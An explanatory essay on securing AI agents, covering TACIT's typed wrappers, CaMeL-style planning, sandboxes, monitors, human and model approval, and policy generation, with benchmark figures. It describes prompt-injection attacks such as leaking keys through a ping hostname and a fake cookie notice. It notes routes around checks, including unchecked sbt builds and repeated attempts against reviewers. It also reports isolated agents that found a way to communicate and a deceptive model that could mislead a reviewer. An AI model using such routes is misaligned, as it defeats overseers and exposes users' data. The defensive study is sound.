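The check also catches the leak in the earlier script, which emailed Ana only if Chi was going to the party. A monitor can't catch this leak by watching a single run. If Chi's plans are in a wrapper, the script has to decide whether to email Ana inside `map`. But `map` accepts only pure functions, and a function that might send an email isn't pure, so the compiler rejects the script whether or not Chi is going.

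To make wrapped text usable, TACIT lets programs pass it to a second, trusted model, such as one running on the company's own computers. The model's answer is also wrapped, so an agent can have a confidential contract summarised and show Ben the summary without seeing the contract or the summary itself.

### What the safe subset forbids

Full Scala has features that would let a program hide what a function can do. For example, a *type cast* tells the compiler to treat a value as having a different type, so a program could relabel a function that prints as a pure one. TACIT compiles the agent's code in a *safe mode* that forbids

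- type casts and pattern matches that the compiler can't check,
- Scala's `caps.unsafe` module, which contains ways around the tracking,
- `@unchecked` annotations, which switch off compiler checks,
- reflection, which lets a running program inspect and call code indirectly, and
- global objects and functions that are not themselves implemented safely.

Safe mode also tracks changes to stored variables, because a function could otherwise leak a text by copying it into a variable outside the wrapper. Programs can still use loops, recursion and functions that take other functions as arguments.

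Exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program, are harder to forbid because even a division by zero causes one. They can leak information, for instance if a function fails only when a secret begins with a certain letter. TACIT catches them and turns them into ordinary values, which a wrapper can hide, but this makes mistakes harder to find. In one version of TACIT, the agent's instructions warn that if a function inside `map` fails, the program seems to succeed but the user sees nothing.

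### Tests of safety and usefulness

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of keys and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, a malicious user either asked for the secrets directly or pretended to be someone entitled to them. They ran each of two models through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in wrappers and once with them as plain text. The table shows how often the agent's output contained no secrets.

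| Model | Wrapped | Plain, all trials | Plain, malicious users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 81.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 27.3% |

A run of 131 trials without a leak can't by itself rule out a leak rate of about 2%. The stronger evidence is that the compiler rejects programs that would leak, whichever model writes them. Without wrappers, whether data leaked depended on whether the model refused.

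Wrapping the secrets didn't make the agents less useful. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with wrappers and 83.3% without, and MiniMax completed 90.0% with them and 88.3% without. Odersky and colleagues suggest that their setup may explain Sonnet's lower figure, because Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

They also compared typed Scala programs with ordinary tool calls on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. The programs did better for all three models in both settings, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points:

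| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, Scala | Shop, tool calls | Shop, Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

Between 0.32% and 7.93% of programs failed to compile on the first attempt, depending on the model and setting, and these needed 1.06 to 1.39 retries on average. Many of the errors were unrelated to secrets, such as unescaped dollar signs, which have a special meaning in some Scala strings.

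On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax resolved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with its usual tools, a difference of five issues. Odersky and colleagues think TACIT did slightly worse because this work relies more on shell commands, which are awkward to express through TACIT's library.

The tau2-bench gains don't show that the restrictions themselves help. The Scala version included exact descriptions of what each tool returns, and Rai's results suggest that this alone can make a large difference. A comparison with unrestricted Python and equally good descriptions would isolate any loss in performance caused by the restricted language. The customer-service programs also handled no wrapped data, so they provide little evidence of how easily models cope with the purity rule. Newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, would probably make fewer compilation errors,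 but the protection doesn't depend on the model.

### Where the guarantee weakens

TACIT doesn't cover leaks through timing. A function inside `map` could run for a long time if a secret begins with a certain letter and stop immediately otherwise, and the agent could measure the delay to learn whether it does.

The guarantee also assumes that the compiler, the trusted model and TACIT's library work correctly. The shared part of the library is about 1,000 lines long. Its developers can mark code, such as a cache of earlier results, as safe even if the compiler can't confirm that it is, but they then have to verify it themselves. Programming-language researchers, including some of TACIT's designers, have machine-checked proofs for the basic type system, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet proved that safe mode as a whole provides the intended guarantees.

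A library can also weaken the protection by omitting a capability requirement. Odersky and colleagues adapted TACIT to AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. In their version, the function that sends money doesn't require an object capability, and the model's instructions say that side effects inside `map` run immediately. The compiler therefore appears to treat a payment as pure. This lets an agent pay a bill it can't read, but text hidden from the agent can then influence a payment.

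External commands are the largest gap. Once a program starts another program, the compiler has no control over what the second program does, and the only remaining guarantee is that the command was on an allowed list. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and give `git diff` and the build tool sbt as examples. But sbt runs Scala code from the project's build files, so an agent that is allowed to edit those files can have sbt run code that the safe-mode compiler never checked.

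### Fixing the plan before reading the data

TACIT prevents secrets from leaking, but it doesn't stop public text from influencing the agent. If a web page contains an instruction to delete Ben's notes and the agent holds the object capability for them, a program that deletes them will compile. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, addresses this problem by having a model write the whole program before the agent reads any untrusted data.

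Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. If Ben asks for a summary of the budget notes to go to Ana, it might write

```
notes = read_file("budget-notes.txt")
summary = reader("Summarise these notes", notes)
send_email("Ana", summary)
```

Here `reader` is a second model that reads the notes but has no tools. If an attacker hides "also send this to me" in the notes, the worst the reader can do is return a bad summary, because the plan contains no other email and the notes can't add one. A special interpreter runs the plan and records where each value came from, so it can also block a call that would send private data to the wrong person.

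Planning ahead makes agents less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks with several cooperating agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had switched off CaMeL's checks on data, so the checks didn't cause the drop. Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. In some tasks, only a tool's result showed that another step was necessary. In others, a tool returned data for a different date range than the plan specified, and the system carried out the rest of the plan anyway.

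The loss is much greater when the agent's actions are supposed to depend on the data. *Trident* (2026) introduced a benchmark with requests such as doing whatever a caterer asks for in an email. CaMeL with GPT-4.1 completed 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, it blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. No attack succeeded. The benchmark comes from the designers of a rival defence, and in 43 of its 45 tasks, part of the plan depends on the data. But GPT-4.1 also did worse with CaMeL on the older AgentDojo benchmark, where it completed 42.3% of tasks, compared with 82.5% without any defence.

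Trident lets a planning model revise the plan after learning a few facts about the untrusted text. The planner can ask questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the email contains an invoice, and the system counts the bits of information in each answer. With a budget of *b* bits for everything an attacker can influence, the attacker can choose among at most 2ᵇ courses of action. Trident completed 54% to 74% of the benchmark's tasks under attack, depending on the model. However, a typical run used 19 to 26 bits for answers alone, enough to distinguish at least half a million cases, so the budget by itself is a weak limit. The budgets in the tests were too high to run out, so the protection came from hiding the raw text from the planner, the policies and a person who approved certain calls.

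A planner can also try to plan in advance for every situation that might arise. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that click and type on a screen. The agents' plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan was for situations that didn't arise. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without this protection, the version with fixed plans solved 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts.

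An attacker can exploit the branches in an agent's plan by choosing which action runs, without adding any new ones. Foerster and colleagues hid a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The plan already contained a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site.

Branches and loops can also leak secrets. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a plan that reads a secret number and contacts a website that many times, so that anyone with the site's log can learn the number by counting the visits. In TACIT, only a function passed to `map` could see the number, and the compiler wouldn't let that function use the network.

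TACIT becomes more like CaMeL when it wraps untrusted text as well as secrets. Odersky and colleagues did this for AgentDojo, so the agent had to write programs to process emails and reviews it couldn't read. Only one of 1,926 attacks succeeded, when the agent quoted a hotel review that recommended a different hotel. With the model o4-mini-high, TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in all four areas of the benchmark, by between 3 and 29 percentage points. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, each system completed more tasks than the other in two areas.

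### How far the parallel with safe-range queries holds

The safe-range test rejects some harmless queries, but each of them has an equivalent that passes. TACIT's compiler also rejects harmless programs. This one prints the same word whatever the key is:

```
key.map { k => println("working"); k.trim }
```

The compiler rejects the program because the function passed to `key.map` prints. If the agent moves `println("working")` in front of `key.map`, the program does the same thing and compiles.

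Odersky and colleagues don't prove that such a rewording always exists, but there is a simple argument for programs that always stop. Call a program harmless if everything it does in the open, such as printing, reading public files and sending emails, is the same whatever the wrapped data contain. We can replace it with a program that works in two steps:

1. It runs the original on an invented text instead of the wrapped one. It performs all the open actions and discards any result meant for a wrapper.
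2. Inside `map`, it repeats only the computation on the real text. Wherever the original would read a public file, it uses what the first step read.

The first step never accesses the secret and the second is pure, so both satisfy the purity rule. As with the translation behind Codd's theorem, nobody has to determine beforehand whether the original program was harmless. If it was, the new program does exactly the same thing. If it wasn't, the new program is still safe but does something different. For example, the script that emails Ana only if Chi is going to the party would decide whether to email her based on the invented text.

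No agent would write programs in this roundabout way. The safety test suggests that agents don't need to, since they completed at least 90% of the ordinary tasks when secrets were wrapped.

The parallel is weaker when it comes to what people want, because hardly anyone needs a query whose answer depends on values outside the database, but people often want a visible action to depend on private data. Suppose Ben asks his assistant to accept an invitation if his private calendar is free that day. Accepting reveals to the sender that Ben is free, so the program isn't harmless in the strict sense, and rewording it can't make it so. If the calendar is in a wrapper, the assistant can't do the task unless someone with permission to open the wrapper releases whether Ben is free that day.

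## Coding agents with a shell

Coding agents do most of their work through external commands, which a compiler like TACIT's can't check. They run tests, install libraries and manage files through a *shell*, a program that starts other programs by name. Some of those programs can run any code they are given, so the shell allows a wider range of actions than any other interface in common use.

The simplest way to restrict a shell is to list the commands an agent may run. Suppose Ben has a coding agent that maintains the company's calendar software, and he lets it run `python` and `make` without asking. It uses them like this:

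```
python count_events.py
make report
```

The first command runs a short program that counts the events in the calendar. The second starts a build tool, which runs the commands listed under "report" in a project file called the Makefile. For now, those print a list of the week's meetings. Both lines are currently harmless, but the agent's job is to edit the project's files, including the program and the Makefile. After an edit, the same two lines could delete the calendar or upload it to a stranger's server. Even if Ben allowed only these exact lines, their effects would still depend on files that the agent can change.

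Forbidding commands by name doesn't work much better. If Ben forbids `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, the agent can still delete them with a Python program. A checker could read each program before it runs, but by Rice's theorem it would have to reject many harmless ones.

Many users have written such rules anyway. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had a rule that allowed every shell command. Another 43% had a rule that allowed any command starting with an interpreter such as `python`, which is nearly as permissive. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports similar rules among OpenAI staff who use the company's agent, Codex. One configuration file always allowed a command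 that starts a second Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor can watch effects instead of command names. Schneider showed that if a monitor can only stop the program, it can enforce only *safety properties*. A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite step, and no later step can undo the violation.

For example, Ben's team may want the agent to *push* code, which means sending it to the shared repository, only if the tests have passed since the last edit. A monitor can enforce this with two states:

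| Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | untested |
| Edit a file | untested |
| Run the tests, all pass | tested |
| Push | tested |
| Edit a file | untested |
| Try to push | the monitor stops the agent |

The second push would break the rule by sending out untested code, and running the tests afterwards wouldn't undo that. The monitor can therefore detect the violation from the trace and prevent it.

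A rule that the agent must eventually delete its temporary files is not a safety property. While the files exist, the agent may still delete them, so the monitor can never conclude that the rule has been broken. Stopping the agent would only leave the files in place. The team could instead require the agent to delete each temporary file before creating another. A monitor can enforce this stricter rule, which leaves at most one file behind.

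Schneider also noted that monitors can't enforce every safety property. For example, "the agent answers within ten minutes" is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor can't enforce it because stopping the agent doesn't produce an answer.

A system with other powers can enforce the clean-up rule. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a container in which Claude runs code for the company's chat application. The container has its own temporary files, which last only for the session, so the agent doesn't have to delete anything.

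Hamlen and colleagues compared monitors with checkers and rewriters. Four policies show the differences:

| Policy | Checker | Monitor | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program stops within 100 steps | yes | yes | yes |
| It never writes to the boot sector | no | yes | yes |
| It behaves as if a secret file didn't exist | no | no | yes |
| It stops on at least one input | no | no | no |

In their model, a monitor can also read the program's text, so it can run any check that a checker could when the program starts. A rewriter can build a monitor into the program, as with the boot-sector guard.

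We can prove the last row by contradiction. Suppose a rewriter could enforce this policy. We could then write a program that computes its own rewritten version, searches for an input on which that version stops, and then runs forever on that input but stops on all others. This program complies with the policy, so the rewriter should have preserved its behaviour, but the original and rewritten versions differ on that input.

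Hamlen and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why enforcement can fail. A mechanism may lack the computing power to determine what to do, or it may not observe the events that matter. More computing power doesn't fix the second problem. The monitor for Ben's team has this problem if it watches only the agent's editing tool. A Python script can then change a file while the monitor's state remains "tested", and the agent can push untested code.

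### Sandboxes in the operating system

Programs normally have to go through the operating system to open a file or contact a server, so a monitor at that level can check every request, whichever program makes it. Claude Code and Codex both use mechanisms built for this purpose, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The limits also apply to any script or program that a command starts. If the agent rewrites `count_events.py` to delete Ben's photos, the operating system blocks the deletion because the photos are outside the project folder.

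By default, an agent in either sandbox can read files and write inside the project folder, but can't use the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that some folders in the project stay read-only, including `.git`, which holds the version history, and `.codex`, which holds settings for Codex.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox needs limits on both files and the network. Without network limits, an agent that follows an attacker's instructions could send out private keys. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

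Turning off the network is stricter than most users need. Ben wouldn't mind the agent going online as long as it didn't reveal private data, but that is a rule about information flow, which no monitor can enforce exactly. So the sandbox blocks all traffic, which means the agent can't download a library. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI partly solves this problem by splitting the work into two phases. The setup phase can use the network and stored secrets to install what the project needs. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work offline.

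Developers can also allow particular internet domains. For its own staff, OpenAI keeps lists of expected and blocked domains and requests approval for unfamiliar ones. But a site that offers downloads may also accept uploads, so an agent allowed to fetch a library from it might also be able to send data out. Anthropic therefore recommends treating each allowed domain as permission to use every function it offers.

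A filter that inspects the contents of traffic can be more precise. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, its requests to a code repository pass through a program outside the sandbox. This program checks details such as which branch the agent is pushing to, and only then adds the real password or key, which the agent never holds and so can't leak. But such filters are new code, and Anthropic has found its custom components less dependable than the established isolation software around them.

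Isolation also has to cover every channel that agents could use to communicate. In July 2026, agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that during this incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate.

Sandboxes greatly reduce the number of decisions left to people. In Anthropic's internal use, they cut permission prompts by 84%. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. But a sandbox can't distinguish useful actions from harmful ones inside its boundary. Deleting a scratch file and deleting a week of unsaved changes are the same operation to the operating system if both are in the project folder.

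### Approval by people

The other 720 actions in OpenAI's sample would each have interrupted the user with a request for approval in Codex's standard mode. People approve nearly all such requests. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in spring 2026 and 97% in August.

Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of whether people read the requests. Each tester worked on a coding task, and at some point one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command that had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

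The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have paid less attention. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes were the same throughout. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing human approval as the default.

Anthropic's model-based reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and missed only 6 that they had caught. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so adding an inattentive person to the model's review would have stopped almost no additional commands.

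Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. They may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject them for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the proposed design. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts.

### Approval by a model

Codex and Claude Code can now send approval requests to a model instead of a person. OpenAI's version, Auto-review, considers only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly because they leave the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes the reviewer without giving Codex new permissions. A separate agent reads the request, assesses the risk and what the user wanted, and explains its decision. In OpenAI's sample, it approved 713 of the 720 requests. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of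 the seven refusals and asked the user after the other three.

Anthropic's version, called auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, run immediately, as do edits inside the project folder. The model reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands. Auto mode ignores permission rules that would allow arbitrary code, such as a general rule for `python`, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the review. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules can't be complete.

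The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to get an action approved, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the reviewer. However, the reviewer sometimes lacks the information to determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or guessed.

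The review has two stages, and their error rates show the trade-off between soundness and loss. A quick first check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of *overeager* ones, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic then has the model reconsider each blocked action more carefully. With this second stage, the review blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of overeager ones.

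Both companies have published error rates for several tests:

| Test | System | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | Claude Code, March 2026 | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Claude Code, March 2026 | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands | Claude Code, August 2026 | 11% |
| Invented attacks by Apollo Research | Claude Code, August 2026 | 7% |
| Invented overeager actions | Codex, April 2026 | 9.7% |
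| Invented prompt injections | Codex, April 2026 | 0.7% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two products, and the first figure is rough because it rests on 52 cases. The 7% in Apollo's test, down from 12%, came after Anthropic had improved the reviewer using some of Apollo's attacks. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The last figure covers three kinds of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included other kinds, such as deleting or altering data, the share missed rose to 9.8%, partly because the reviewer classified some of these actions as too minor to block.

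In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a user's request to "clean up" a proposed change as permission to overwrite the shared history. A more capable model may interpret such requests better, but it can't determine what the user wanted if the user never said.

An agent that keeps trying also has more chances to get a dangerous action past the reviewer. If the reviewer had an independent 11% chance of missing each dangerous action, three attempts would get at least one through about 30% of the time. Claude Code limits repeated attempts by returning to human approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In practice, similar attempts probably succeed or fail together, but the limit is useful whether or not they do.

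The benefit of model review beyond the agent's own caution is harder to determine. In tests for Anthropic, the firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded without safeguards and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about two thirds. With Anthropic's models, only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode and none with it, so there were almost no successful attacks for the review to prevent. The tests used a browser connection made by Trajectory Labs, without OpenAI's or Anthropic's own browser protections.

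Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users who chose auto mode may have been doing different work, so auto mode's review may not account for the whole difference.

Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to provide deterministic guarantees, and their testers found ways to mislead Auto-review. They also warn that Auto-review isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a dangerous request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions. Like the models that check SQL against a permission list, a reviewing model is most useful when a deterministic mechanism limits the damage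 from its mistakes.

### How products combine fixed rules and models

Most products use several of these layers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production systems as of April 2026. Sixteen limited which files, tools or networks an agent could reach, fifteen asked people for approval while the agent worked, and fourteen let someone write rules for its behaviour.

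They found that no system relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Auto mode has since moved Claude Code closer to relying on a model alone. A model now decides on most shell commands by default, though fixed rules still run first and a person remains the fallback.

Systems enforce some of these rules much more reliably than others. Wang and colleagues examined 14 sets of rules in these products, counting each set separately when a product had several. In five, the rules were instructions in ordinary language, such as those in Claude Code's `CLAUDE.md` file, and the system relied solely on the agent's own model to follow them. A prompt injection that contradicts such a rule can override it. One product, CrewAI, used a second model as a checker. The others mostly relied on programs that apply fixed rules, on code that runs before or after an action, or on the operating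 system.

An agent's permissions also tend to grow, because choosing "always allow" expands them in most products and users rarely narrow them again. Wang and colleagues found no product that showed users how far the agent's permissions had expanded during a session.

How reliably a rule restricts an agent depends largely on who writes it. Users mostly write rules as plain sentences, which depend on the model following them, while developers and administrators write configuration files or code that a program can enforce. If a user writes "never touch the payroll folder" in the agent's instructions, the agent will probably comply. If an administrator blocks the folder in the sandbox, the operating system denies every attempt to open it, but someone has to know how to write that rule and which folders it should cover.

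## Writing policies and supplying proofs as agents improve

Fixed tools already limit what an agent can access, so nobody has to write a separate policy. The developer who writes the SQL behind `my_events()` also decides which data Ben's assistant can reach. If the assistant writes its own SQL, someone has to state that decision separately, in views or row filters that also cover queries nobody has thought of yet. If it has a shell, the policy must cover files, programs and network addresses too. With a wider interface, developers spend less time building tools but more time writing policies. Writing a policy can take a long time, and one of Blockaid's developers needed about a month to write one for a single online shop.

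### From intentions to rules

The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and requests a fixed list of permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent has no such fixed purpose. The user describes the task in a sentence or two, and it may change along the way, so the right permissions change too. Users also think about meetings and secrets, while the enforcer handles commands and network addresses.

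An attack on Claude Code shows how a rule can fail to serve its purpose. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but not before running `ping`, which tests whether a computer is reachable. By hiding an instruction in a code file, an attacker could make the agent read secret keys and ping a computer name that contained them. Looking up that name sent the keys to the attacker's server.

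Ideally, a written instruction and its formal version would lead to the same decision in every situation the agent can reach. No program can check this with certainty, because ordinary language is ambiguous. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves open how to compare the two versions reliably and how to limit any remaining mismatch, even after someone has defined terms such as "sensitive".

A policy can also block exactly the intended queries and still reveal too much. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, hospital staff are allowed to see each patient's doctor and the diseases each doctor treats, but not a patient's disease. If John's doctor treats only two diseases, the staff can infer that John has one of them.

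### Extracting a policy from code

Zhang and colleagues found that the reason for a view is usually easy to see once the view is written, but that views are hard to come up with, especially for rare cases. A program that drafts them would therefore help. Many web applications already contain access checks, and Ote, a tool that Zhang and colleagues presented in July 2026, turns these checks into views for applications written in Ruby on Rails.

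Suppose the page for a calendar event runs these two queries, and stops after the first if it returns no row:

```
SELECT * FROM Attendances
WHERE user_id = [current user] AND event_id = [requested event]

SELECT * FROM Events WHERE id = [requested event]
```

Ote runs the page repeatedly and records each query along with the conditions that led to it. After each run, an SMT solver looks for inputs that would make the page take a different branch. In one run, the attendance row exists and the page fetches the event. Ote combines the two queries from this run into a view:

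```
SELECT e.* FROM Attendances a JOIN Events e ON e.id = a.event_id
WHERE a.user_id = [current user]
```

Ote drops the number of the requested event, because a user can request any event. The result is equivalent to V₃, the view of events that Ben attends. Finally, Ote uses Blockaid to remove views that add no information to the others.

Each branch in the code can double the number of runs, but many branches affect only the layout of a page. A language model identifies these so that Ote can skip them. Without this step, five pages didn't finish within ten hours. With it, Ote processed six pages in each of three applications:

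| Application | Views | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| diaspora\*, a social network | 134 | 4.7 hours |
| Autolab, course software | 144 | 3.9 hours |
| The Odin Project, a programming course | 24 | 59 minutes |

The drafts exposed places where the older handwritten policies allowed too much or too little access. The Autolab policy gave course assistants access to records in disabled courses and omitted attachments that instructors need. The disabled check on exam submissions was discovered because no view for submissions mentioned the exam column. A developer had disabled the check by writing the column's name as `exam?` instead of `exam`.

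A person still has to review the draft, because Ote extracts what the application does, which may differ from what it should do. Ote can also miss queries, since it tests only tables with at most two rows. The review is manageable but takes some work. In diaspora\*, the reviewers replaced 36 of the 39 views about user profiles with four broader ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that people may approve a plausible draft without reading it closely. A coding agent could also read the application and write the policy directly, but they expect its mistakes to be harder to trace, whereas Ote links each view to a run that produced it.

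An assistant could combine the information in these views in ways that no page does. But if Ben's assistant needs a fact that no page shows, someone has to decide whether to add it to the policy.

### Policies written by models

Other rules exist only as text. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a system that translates such text into Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services. One model writes the Cedar rules. A program then checks them for syntax errors and contradictions, and a second model checks whether they match the text. The first model revises the rules until they pass.

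Mondl and colleagues tested it on a medical records agent whose written policy has 88 rules. Other researchers had already turned 23 of these into code by hand. Mondl and colleagues applied their Cedar rules, plus some that a model had copied from the hand-coded version, to recordings of the agent's work. On ordinary tasks, the agent tried to change a record in 259 runs, and Cedar blocked 253 of those runs.

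Mondl and colleagues take the high number as evidence that their translation covers more of the policy. But a policy that blocked every change would have produced an even higher one. The two rules that blocked the most actions require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before each change. An agent that knew these rules might have complied, but the test used recorded actions, which couldn't change after a refusal. The test therefore doesn't show whether the agent could still do its job under the policy.

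A solver can check a model's policy for some kinds of mistakes. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, describe each tool call by a fixed set of facts, such as whether the task requires this tool and whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Each fact has a few possible values. A model proposes rules based on tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and earlier attacks, and an SMT solver called Z3 checks them against fixed safety requirements. It searches for facts *r* and a decision *v* such that

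*Policy(r, v) and not Safe(r, v)*.

Suppose Ben's assistant must never send an email to an address from an untrusted web page, but the proposed rule allows any email that the task requires. The solver finds the case where the task requires an email and the address came from such a page. The model then adds a condition to exclude that case. Because the facts have finitely many combinations, the solver can rule out a violation in all of them. No algorithm can do the same for arbitrary programs. However, a model determines some of the facts while the agent works. If that model classifies an attacker's address as trusted, the policy may allow the email.

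Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the policies, with human review. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of tasks that require the agent to follow some instructions from third parties, ActGov reduced the success rate of attacks on DeepSeek-v4-pro from 8.6% to 0.7%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there were no attacks, from 76.7% to 60.0%.

When models wrote the policies without human review, attacks rarely succeeded whichever model wrote them, but the number of completed tasks varied widely. The agent completed 53% of its tasks with policies by DeepSeek-v4-pro, and around 30% with policies by Qwen3.6-flash or MiniMax-M2.5. Policies also transferred poorly. With one developed for AgentDojo, the agent completed only 10% of the AgentDyn tasks, although no attack succeeded. This policy blocked unfamiliar tasks, for which an open-ended interface is most useful.

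*Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDA, a system that lets researchers measure the effect of policy quality separately from enforcement. CoDA works with diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing from left to right. At each step, CoDA suppresses forbidden tool names and arguments. A model writes the policy from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted text. Writing the policy takes 5 to 9 seconds and costs about 1 to 4 cents.

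Cardei and colleagues compared these policies with drafts that people had revised over several rounds. The attacker could adapt each attack up to 100 times. The table shows the results for banking tasks with the model DiffusionGemma:

| Policy | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 54.2% |
| Revised by people | 0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.8% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.0% | 50.7% |
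| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 52.1% |

Enforcement was the same in every row but the first, so the successful attacks in the last three rows came from gaps in the policies. For some tasks, a good policy is hard to write. If Ben asks his assistant to pay the bill in a certain file, nobody can specify the recipient in advance, and CoDA leaves that field unrestricted. A safe policy would have to withhold the payment tool, which would make the task fail. This may be why agents completed fewer tasks under the revised policies.

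On tasks in the workplace chat app Slack, the models erred in the other direction. Under the standard attacks, the agent completed about 43% of these tasks with policies written by models and 57% with policies that people had revised using test results. Because of those revisions, Cardei and colleagues treat the revised policies as an upper limit on policy quality.

### Programs that come with a proof

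Once a policy exists, an agent can do part of the work of enforcing it. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a way for an operating system to run untrusted code safely. The operating system publishes a safety policy, and whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that the program complies. Once a small checker has verified the proof, the program runs without further checks. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) applies the idea to any host that runs untrusted programs.

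Suppose a program may write at most 1,000 bytes to a log, and Ben's assistant submits this one, in which `len(line)` is the length of a line in bytes:

```
total = 0
for line in lines:
    if total + len(line) <= 1000:
        write(line)
        total = total + len(line)
```

The assistant also submits a claim: before each pass through the loop, `total` equals the number of bytes written so far and is at most 1,000. The proof has three steps:

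1. Before the first pass, the program has written nothing and `total` is 0.
2. If the `if` condition is false, the program writes nothing and `total` stays the same.
3. If the condition is true, the number of bytes and `total` both grow by `len(line)`, and the condition ensures that the new total is at most 1,000.

The checker only has to confirm that each step follows from the program's text and the rules of arithmetic. It doesn't matter who wrote the program or how they found the claim. If someone deletes the `if` line, the third step no longer follows and the checker rejects the program.

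The agent now does the hard part, which is finding the right claim. A better agent can find proofs for more programs, so the same checker accepts more harmless programs and remains just as sound, but it still can't accept all of them. If every harmless program had a proof, one could search for a proof and a violation at the same time, and one of the searches would always succeed. That would give an exact checker for arbitrary programs, which is impossible by Rice's theorem.

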